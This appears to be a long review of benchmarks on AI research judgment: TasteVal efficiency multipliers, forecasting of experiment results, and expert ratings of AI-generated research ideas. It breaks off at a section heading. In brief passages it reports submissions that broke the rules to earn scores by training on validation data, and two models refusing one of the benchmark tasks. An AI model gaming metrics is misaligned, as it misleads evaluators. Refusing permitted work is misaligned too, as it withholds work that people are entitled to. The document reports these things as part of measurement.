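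Jaffe and Sherburn combine the tasks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. To see why, suppose a model reaches the comparison score four times as fast as the expert on one task (4x) and takes four times as long on another (0.25x). The advantages are equal and opposite, so the overall result should be 1x. The ordinary average is (4 + 0.25)/2, or about 2.1x, which makes the model look about twice as efficient as the expert. If we compare the expert with the model instead, the values become 0.25x and 4x, and the average is again about 2.1x, which makes the expert look about twice as efficient as the model. The geometric mean is √(4 × 0.25) = 1 in both directions.

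Direct comparison with an expert fails for very weak models because, if a model's final score is below the expert's first submission, the multiplier can't show how far below. It is also less informative for very strong models, since it records how soon they passed the expert's final score but not how far they went afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in time, then convert the result to a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If Opus 5.0 were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts, and a newer model 1.6 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model would score 2.4x.

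The conversion is a weak point because the ratio between two references can vary up to ninefold across tasks. It matters less for the trend, since the recent doubling time barely changed when Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts instead.

The second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores time:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) / (expert's final score − naive score)

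The naive score comes from a weak submission that requires no judgment. RE-Bench uses the same kind of scale, but with METR's reference solution in place of the best expert. The model in the example above finished at 1.5 to the expert's 1, so its performance multiplier is 1.5x.

### Results

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
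| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
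| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 beat the best experts, with a compute multiplier of 2.3x. The interval runs from 1.15x to 4.37x, so its real advantage could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. It is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1x. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated these refusals as missing data. This would have inflated both models' results if the refused task was hard. But when Jaffe and Sherburn scored all the models on the same seven tasks, Opus 5.5's result was still 2.25x.

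The intervals are wide mostly because there are so few tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated them by randomly resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the multiplier each time. A model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are drawn. But an unusual task tends to shift all the models' multipliers together, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier.

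In RE-Bench, human experts trailed the agents at first but overtook them when both had more time. TasteVal shows no such pattern. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had stopped earlier, Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0x and 2.4x at every budget from 10 to 40 hours. They also found no clear evidence that the experts would have beaten the agents with more than 40 hours. Recent models keep improving for longer than older ones did. After the thirtieth GPU hour, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen submission, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

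The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn tried nearly every model's release date as a possible break, fitting one line before it and another after. The lines fit best with the break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. A change this clear appeared in fewer than one in a thousand simulations with no break. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold.

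The faster trend covers less than a year of releases, but it doesn't depend entirely on the latest ones. Without the two newest models, a break still appeared in 82% of the redrawn datasets, and the median doubling time was still 3.0 months.

### How both trends can be true

Final scores tell a much calmer story. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant break.

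The two trends are compatible because research projects usually bring diminishing returns. Early experiments find the large improvements, and later ones add less and less. In this invented example, every doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score:

| | Score after 10 hours | After 20 hours | After 40 hours | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1x | 1.0x |
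| Model A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2x | 1.1x |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4x | 1.2x |

Model A reaches the expert's final score in half the time, and Model B in a quarter. The compute multiplier doubles from Model A to Model B, while the final score rises by only about 9%. The real models behaved similarly, with the compute multiplier rising by 78% from Opus 5.0 to Opus 5.5 and the performance multiplier by 3%.

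Diminishing returns may also explain part of the break. An expert passes low scores quickly, so when a weak model improves a lot, the expert may need only a little longer to match it. Near the top, where the expert's progress is slow, matching even a small improvement takes many GPU hours. The compute multiplier could therefore start growing faster even if models improved at a steady pace. Using three reference points reduces this problem, because each model is compared with a reference of similar strength, but it may not remove it.

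It is also possible that final scores have started improving slightly faster and that eight tasks are too few to show it. The most likely date for a break in final scores was also 11 December 2025, but a change of that size would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

Which trend matters depends on what is scarce. If a company has plenty of ideas but too few GPUs, reaching the same result in half the time is a real gain, and the compute multiplier measures it. But the 3.0-month figure does not mean that AI systems' research results are becoming twice as good every three months.

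### What the experts did better

Jaffe and Sherburn read transcripts of the runs and found that the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. Training the same model twice with different random settings gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored changes that improved the score by less than that.

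Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A Researcher with this habit might base its next ten experiments on an improvement that was only luck.

The experts usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each. Bundling them may save time, but it makes an idea harder to abandon halfway through. Fable 5.1 cancelled an average of 0.6 experiments per run, usually because of a bug, while the best expert runs averaged 5.4 cancellations.

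Supervisors spend years teaching these habits, yet the models did very well without them. One likely reason is that TasteVal deliberately uses tasks with little noise in the scoring. Reading results carelessly does less harm when most results are clear. The experts' caution should help more on noisier problems, or where a single training run is very expensive, and the gap between them and the models could shrink or reverse there, though TasteVal doesn't test this.

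### Does the split distort the result?

Separating the roles could lower a model's performance. A researcher who writes the code sees every warning message and odd intermediate result, while TasteVal's Researcher sees only a report. To measure this effect, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do all eight tasks alone, with the same budgets.

The model scored 0.80x alone and 0.84x through the Coder. The ratio between the two is 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so there was no sign that using the Coder lowered the score, but a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected. Each run cost $101 alone and $190 through the Coder. The lone agent scored its work about half as often and was slightly more likely to act on noise in the validation score. The comparison used only one model, which was also the Coder. A model with excellent judgment and weaker coding might gain much more from the split.

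Thinking time makes a larger difference. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97x at the middle and 1.29x at the highest. The researchers also built a scaffold that made the model write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. On the six tasks in this comparison, the extra thinking made Opus 5.0 about 1.38 times as efficient as at its highest ordinary setting, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain. It also raised the total cost by 53%.

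The transcripts suggest that any gain came from more patient planning. With more time to think, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It also searched the literature more widely. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately. If the extra thinking does help, TasteVal partly measures how patiently a model plans, which a developer can improve by giving the model more time to think, without training a better one.

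Cheating could have inflated the scores too. An AI auditor checked every run for submissions that broke the rules to earn their scores, and the researchers confirmed each case by hand. They found no cheating in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting. Among other submissions, the most common violation was training on the validation data.

### Is this taste, or only optimising a metric?

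One could object that TasteVal measures how well the Researcher optimises a metric rather than its taste, since every task asks it to improve a given number. A great scientist may be good at this, but so may someone who has never had an interesting idea.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI safety research. It recommends giving AI systems "number-go-up tasks", its term for problems with a numeric, easily checked result. People would still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising, and why.

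Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this in their list of limitations. They note that the models did not choose the problem and that the signal of progress was unusually clear. They also note that the strongest submissions contained no novel ideas and no surprising borrowings from other fields. They write that progress so far has relied on "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning that models have become better at adjusting settings and adapting known methods. They warn that the trend may slow if further progress requires something deeper.

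Still, a Researcher with only a couple of dozen experiments can't try everything. The older models had the same Coder, metric and GPU budget as the new ones, and they did far worse. The experts needed about 7% of o1's GPU time, or less than three hours, to match its final score. Models like o1 typically found one working solution and then spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. Optimising the metric with so little thought scores badly on TasteVal. The better Researchers must have chosen better experiments or learned more from them, because the Coder was the same.

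Jaffe and Sherburn also tested what happens when the metric is hidden. They rewrote four tasks and told the Researcher that a score existed but not how it was calculated. They also removed the validation data and validation scores, so the Researcher had to work out for itself what counted as progress.

| | Normal version | Metric hidden | Share remaining (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12x | 0.54x | 49% (19–104%) |
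| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14x | 0.057x | 40% (13–110%) |

The multiplier roughly halved for both models. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, though one would expect a drop. The experts didn't attempt the rewritten tasks, so the new figures compare a model without the metric to a person who had it. They are therefore a lower limit on how the models would do in a fair comparison.

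The models' behavior without the metric is more informative than their scores. Both made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would look like and found public datasets to match. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is a part of judgment that the normal version leaves out, and the newer model seems to have done it better. However, it could still rely on someone having a score in mind, which a researcher with a new question can't do.

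The evidence on novelty is harder to interpret. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. In the nine-language task, adjusting the learning rate would count as "tuned". Combining a published spam filter with a published way of balancing languages would count as "composed", and changing how one of those methods works would count as "modified". A submission counted as "invented" only if at least one of its structural parts appeared nowhere in the literature.

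None of the 540 was invented. A further search of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs also found no inventions. The better runs relied less on tuning. Most submissions in runs with a multiplier below 0.5x were tuned, while most in runs above that were composed. Modified submissions were very rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experts' results weaken this apparent support for the objection. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed, 8% were modified and none were invented. Since people who do research for a living didn't invent anything either when they had 40 GPU hours and a clear score to improve, the absence of invention reflects the tasks more than the models. It also means that TasteVal can't show whether a model would come up with a new idea when a problem required one.

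The objection is right that the test is limited, but those limits don't justify dismissing it. Choosing the next experiment and learning from the last one are parts of judgment, even when someone else has picked the goal. Applying the result to research taste as a whole is harder to justify. Jaffe and Sherburn do this in their forecasts by assuming that the unmeasured parts improve at the same rate as the measured ones. There is reason for caution, because *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems' research proposals fell well short of those from human research communities.

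A Researcher in TasteVal also has no way to say that a problem isn't worth solving. Someone given the nine-language task might reasonably argue that a model with 33.5 million parameters is too small for us to learn much from it about choosing text for a large one, and that the 40 GPU hours should go to something else. If they were right, rejecting the task might be the best research decision of the project, but it would earn no points.

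## Can AI systems predict how an experiment will turn out?

Researchers can skip an experiment if they already know its result, so better predictions save computing time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of rival ideas and can afford to test only one idea from each pair. It would pick the better idea about 50 times by tossing a coin, and about 77 times by using a predictor that is right 77% of the time. Predictions are also easy to grade, because someone can run the experiment and compare the results without having to decide whether the idea was interesting.

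Prediction is only part of research judgment, though. A model could predict results accurately without being able to propose experiments or recognise important ones. Experiments with predictable results also yield less information. By the entropy formula given earlier, an experiment with a 50% chance of success yields 1 bit, while one with a 95% chance yields only about 0.29 bits. A good researcher uses predictions to avoid experiments with near-certain results, but must also judge whether the answer to an uncertain one would matter.

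### Which of two ideas works better?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for predicting which AI research ideas will work. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its safety rules. The model being tested must predict which method did better on most of the benchmarks researchers used to compare them.

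The questions come from papers at AI conferences. Wen and colleagues paired only methods that appeared in the same paper, because two papers may test their methods under different conditions. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. Students then checked the test questions against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The test set has 1,585 pairs.

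To limit contamination, every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ends. Their system first searches for older papers that might help. It writes a query, retrieves 15 papers, summarises each in relation to the question, discards the irrelevant ones and repeats the search if necessary. On 600 of the pairs, summaries of full papers raised GPT-4.1's score from 42.0% without any search to 53.0%. With abstracts alone, it scored 38.8%.

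Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on 6,000 older pairs from this one task. Its accuracy on the full test rose from 51.9% to 77%. Other models they tested without fine-tuning, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well as the original GPT-4.1. When they trained the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. The best version therefore gives answers without explanations, which makes it hard for a researcher to tell when to overrule it.

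Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair and spending an average of nine minutes per judgment. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, gives 27 (60.0%). The system did well, but it beat those experts by only two pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 50% to 77%. The researchers also worked from summaries and spent much less time than most researchers would before committing months to an idea.

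### What does guessing score?

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. Wen and colleagues therefore asked every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if the model was right both times:

score = share of pairs with the same answer both times × accuracy on those pairs

A model that guesses at random for every answer scores 25% on average. If it guesses once per pair and keeps that answer, it averages 50%, and if it always picks the first option, it scores 0. Wen and colleagues may be too harsh in describing the unmodified models as no better than guessing. For example, a model that answers consistently on 80% of pairs, and is right on 65% of those, would score 52%, about the same as GPT-4.1. The scoring rule also put the system at a disadvantage against the human experts, who answered each question only once.

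*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule but treats 25% as the score for guessing. Its dataset is much larger, with 11,488 pairs, although 10,619 are for training and only 869 for testing. The pairs come from Papers with Code, a website that collected leaderboards of published results. Each question compares two ideas on a single benchmark, and the ideas may come from different papers.

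Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5, without fine-tuning, scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The fine-tuned model did better when the ideas differed more, scoring 70.9% on pairs about one standard deviation apart and 85.6% on pairs about two apart.

This result is impressive for such a small model, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict the results of new research. Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but both sets draw on the same leaderboards and the same years. On 705 pairs from newer leaderboards outside language processing, the small model no longer led, scoring 45.7% to GPT-5's 46.0%. Some of its skill does carry over, since its best version scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied.

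### Published winners and revealing descriptions

Both datasets depend on published papers, which over-represent successes. Researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse than existing ones, so when a pair contains a paper's own method and an older one, the new method will usually have performed better. A model could therefore score well by recognizing which idea is newer, without understanding either. The datasets also omit ideas that failed in the first week and never reached a paper, even though researchers spend much of their time trying to avoid such ideas.

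The wording of the descriptions can also reveal which method performed better. A paper usually describes its own method at length and competing methods in a few sentences, sometimes unfairly. Wen and colleagues therefore based their description of each older method on the paper that introduced it. They also instructed the language model that wrote the descriptions to leave out any results.

Wen and colleagues then looked for remaining clues that the system might be using to pick the winner. It was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. The researchers also tested 289 of the hundreds of other possible clues that a language model suggested, such as more advanced mathematics. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a clue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed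 to the loser. The system did worst when the losing idea was more complex or more specialised. Clues like these may therefore help it, but no single one explains most of its success. Wen and colleagues accept that it may rely on clues they didn't find.

Mule and colleagues have more reason to worry about this, because most of their trained models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. One version, which had learned to give reasons, sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent" when neither description had a date.

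The best check uses unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 from an earlier study, about half from an AI agent and half from human experts. Researchers had already implemented them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The system was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%, compared with 77% on published work. A drop is what one would expect if publication made the task easier, but the sample is too small to tell, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 78%. All the ideas were also about prompting language models, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of research.

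### Predicting the next score

Jaffe and Sherburn avoided published papers by using experiments from TasteVal, in which models and human experts all direct the same programmer. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. The model reads the task, an experiment's description, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run, then predicts that experiment's validation score as a number.

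An error of one point is small if scores usually jump by ten points between experiments, but large if they move by a tenth of a point. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divide each error by the typical change earlier in the run:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores

For example, suppose the earlier scores were 50, 54 and 52. They changed by 4 and then by 2, an average of 3. If the next experiment scores 55 and the model predicted 53.5, the scaled error is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions can't dominate the average.

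Two simple rules serve as baselines. Always predicting the run's last score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make errors, because the same experiment can score differently each time it is repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this noise alone causes an error of at least 0.211. The true minimum is probably higher, because the reruns don't include differences in how the Coder implements a description.

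The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error at around 0.41. The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

Prediction has improved surprisingly slowly, given that the compute multiplier on the same benchmark has recently doubled every three months. Newer models may have gained more from proposing better experiments than from predicting their results. Alternatively, slightly better predictions may save a lot of computing time when a run involves a couple of dozen decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn's results can't separate these explanations.

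The experiments may be harder to predict than average, because a sensible researcher skips the ones with obvious results. The test also has no human baseline, so we don't know whether an expert would do better than 0.41.

### Can agents forecast their own experiments?

Researchers mostly have to predict the results of their own experiments. Kanke (2026) tested this in *RTASTE* with six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Kanke gave them seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, recent enough that there was little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of several copies. Each time, it read the paper, searched the literature and proposed five cheap experiments. One model's provider refused one request, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

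Before each experiment, the agent named a measurable event, such as one method beating another by at least five percentage points, and gave its probability. It also ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate AI agent then wrote the code and ran each experiment, regardless of rank, with at most 45 minutes on a machine with one GPU. Kanke deleted the results and reran the code on a fresh machine to determine whether the event occurred.

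Three language models judged whether each experiment had followed its plan, whether its evidence was valid and how valuable it was. Two of them also searched for earlier work that answered the same question. Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

The named event occurred in 37% of the sound experiments. That doesn't mean the agents were wrong 63% of the time, because an agent that gave an event a 20% chance expected it not to happen. Kanke therefore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

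Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Model that designed the experiments | Event occurred | Agent's Brier score | Score for always forecasting that rate |
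|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |

The last column, p(1 − p), is the score from giving every event the same probability p, where p is the share of events that occurred. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known p in advance. Five of the six models still beat it, but GPT-6 Luna would have done better by giving every event a 29% chance. Overall, the agents scored 0.192, while a forecaster who knew only how often events had occurred for the other six papers would have scored 0.240.

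The agents therefore had some idea of what would happen, but designing the experiments gave them no clear advantage in predicting the results. When Kanke showed a fresh copy of the same model only the paper and the five plans, its forecasts were about as accurate as the agents'. Reading the code and searching the literature had not measurably improved the agents' forecasts. Kanke points out that each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so it may already have contained most of what the agent knew.

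The two Claude models gave probabilities that were too low on average, and the other four gave probabilities that were too high.

An event can also fail to occur when the idea behind it is right. In one case, four agents' experiments tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four results supported this idea. The event occurred for the three agents that had required a difference of at least five percentage points, but not for the fourth, which had required eight. GPT-6 Astra's event rate is low for a similar reason. It usually required one end of a confidence interval, rather than the average result, to pass the threshold. Half of the sound experiments whose event did not occur still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

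The rankings were less useful than the forecasts. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the first experiment the agent wrote down worked about as well. The agents also tended to prefer safe choices. The event occurred for 47% of their first choices and 29% of their last.

Language models made all these judgments, and they saw each experiment's outcome before judging its value. In a check on the first paper, the judges caught eight of ten defects that another model had planted. This suggests they can catch obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show that an experienced researcher would agree with them about which experiments were worth doing.

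### How the format and field change the result

Two tests from the natural sciences give very different impressions of how well models predict results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, in which the test-taker sees two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary and picks the real one. The fake version has the same background and methods but a different result. A later paper that used the benchmark, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, gives the example of changing "decreases" to "increases". On 200 such pairs, 15 language models averaged 81.4% correct and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers from people in the top fifth for expertise on the question raised the human figure to 66.2%.

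Luo and colleagues calculated how improbable each version's wording was according to the model, a measure called perplexity, and counted the more probable version as the model's choice, so the models never had to state a prediction. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. This suggests the test may reward familiarity with how neuroscience findings usually read more than careful reasoning about an experiment. However, the models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the papers.

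For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers published after March 2025. They turned off web search so that models couldn't look up the answers. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% ask for a written answer and 28% ask for a number that must fall within a range set by experts. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

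| Test | What the test-taker does | Guessing | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Picks the real result from two | 50% | 81.4% on average | 63.4% |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Picks the better of two ideas | 25–50% for models, 50% for people | 64.4% after fine-tuning | 48.9% by majority vote |
| Mule and colleagues | Picks the better of two ideas | 25–50% | 77.1% after fine-tuning, 61.1% for GPT-5 | Not tested |
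| SciPredict | Chooses, explains or gives a number | About 10–13% | 14–26% | About 20% |

The score expected from guessing on *SciPredict* assumes that each multiple-choice question has three or four options and that guessing never gives a correct answer on the other questions. The weakest model scored barely above it.

The tests in the table differ in format as well as field, so the table doesn't show that models are good at neuroscience and bad at chemistry. *SciPredict* provides better evidence about the effect of format. Models were generally less accurate on written answers than on multiple choice, and less accurate still on numerical answers. They also did better in some fields than others. A laboratory planning an experiment seldom has a list of possible results that includes the right one, so the harder formats are closer to real work. But a researcher choosing between two methods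 needs to know only which is better, so a pairwise test is more realistic for that decision.

The models' accuracy rose by about three percentage points when experts supplied facts from earlier studies, but usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes. The newest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5.2, are about a year old, so current models may do better.

Sehwag and colleagues asked people and models to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The two groups differed most in how well these ratings showed which predictions to trust. Human accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions that experts considered impossible to about 80% on those they considered very feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave. In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when they were more confident,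 but Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the difference in perplexity rather than by asking the models to rate themselves.

A predictor that is right 20% of the time can still save money if a laboratory can tell which of its predictions are likely to be right. The human ratings in *SciPredict* could help identify them, because the models were also more accurate on questions that experts had rated as feasible to predict. A laboratory could therefore have an expert pick out the proposed experiments whose results seem predictable, then use a model's predictions to decide which of those to skip.

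## How good are the research ideas that AI systems propose?

A model that predicts results well can help choose between ideas, but someone has to propose them first. Grading an idea is harder than grading a prediction, because there is no single result to compare it with. Researchers have graded ideas using experts' opinions of the proposal, experts' opinions of the finished project, and the choices human scientists made in the same situation.

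### Blind ratings of proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from an AI agent with ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They recruited participants through Slack groups, social media and a conference, and required at least one paper at a major AI venue. Each writer had ten days to produce one proposal and spent an average of 5.5 hours on it. Writers received $300, plus $1,000 for the five ideas with the best ratings. Seventy-nine researchers, including 24 of the writers, reviewed the proposals.

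Si and colleagues had to rule out differences unrelated to the quality of the ideas. If the agent had preferred safe topics, for instance, reviewers might have scored its ideas lower because of the topics. Every idea therefore concerned prompting (finding better ways to put a task to a language model) and belonged to one of seven topics, such as social bias, factual accuracy or mathematics. Each researcher picked a topic, and the agent wrote a proposal on the same one.

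The reviewers did not know who or what had written each proposal, but writing style could also have given the source away. All the proposals followed one template, with a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in a uniform style, and Si checked that each human idea had kept its content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

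The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It searched for relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were left to rank, so generating more ideas mostly produced repeats. The ideas the agent ranked highest formed one group of AI ideas, and Si chose another group by hand from the same pool. Reviewers scored every idea from 1 to 10.

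| | Human ideas | AI ideas, agent's choice | AI ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, whether Si and colleagues analysed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The small difference in feasibility could easily be chance, and so could the difference in overall score between the human ideas and the AI ideas that the agent picked. The AI ideas that Si picked scored higher overall than the human ones in two of the three analyses. This suggests that the agent could generate ideas reviewers liked but was worse than a researcher at recognising them.

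The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on before. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into halves and checked how often one half's scores matched the other half's view of which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 71.9% for papers about language models at a major AI conference, where reviewers can see results.

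Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so a proposal could score well even if they doubted that anyone could carry it out.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to turn these proposals into finished projects. Participants named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether it came from a person or the agent. If ideas had not been assigned at random, participants would have picked the ones that looked best, or the strongest researchers might have ended up with one kind of idea. Nineteen participants carried out human ideas and 24 AI ideas. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method.

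Each participant had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe them in a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code blind. These are the average scores for the same 43 ideas before and after:

| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
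| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas had started higher but ended lower, though with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes it significant on most measures, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

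The reviewers' comments explain much of the drop. Reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work, and many assumed it would. Those who read the finished papers could see, for example, that an elaborate method had barely beaten a simple prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

Some AI proposals were too ambitious for a three-month project. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which excited its first reviewers. The participant replaced these raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Participants dropped human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

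Careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to be the explanation either. The people who carried them out spent less time, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers gave both groups the same score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the proposal. Selection may have contributed, because the agent kept only the few ideas that an AI ranker rated highest out of thousands, and this favours ideas that seem better in writing than they prove to be when tested.

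A rating before execution is therefore a forecast, and in this case the forecasts were too generous to AI proposals. Collecting more ideas averages out random disagreement among reviewers but not this bias, so a larger study of the same kind would only have increased confidence in the wrong winner. The ratings also predicted the results of individual ideas poorly, since scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. The same caution applies to any claim that AI ideas, including those from newer models, match or beat human ones before execution.

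The scores describe one agent from mid-2024, working on prompting. Current models know far more and plan more carefully, so their ideas may not lose two points for effectiveness. The experimental design remains much more useful than the results. The experiment would also cost less to repeat, because a coding agent could now do much of the work that took each participant about a hundred hours.

### Comparing proposals with later papers

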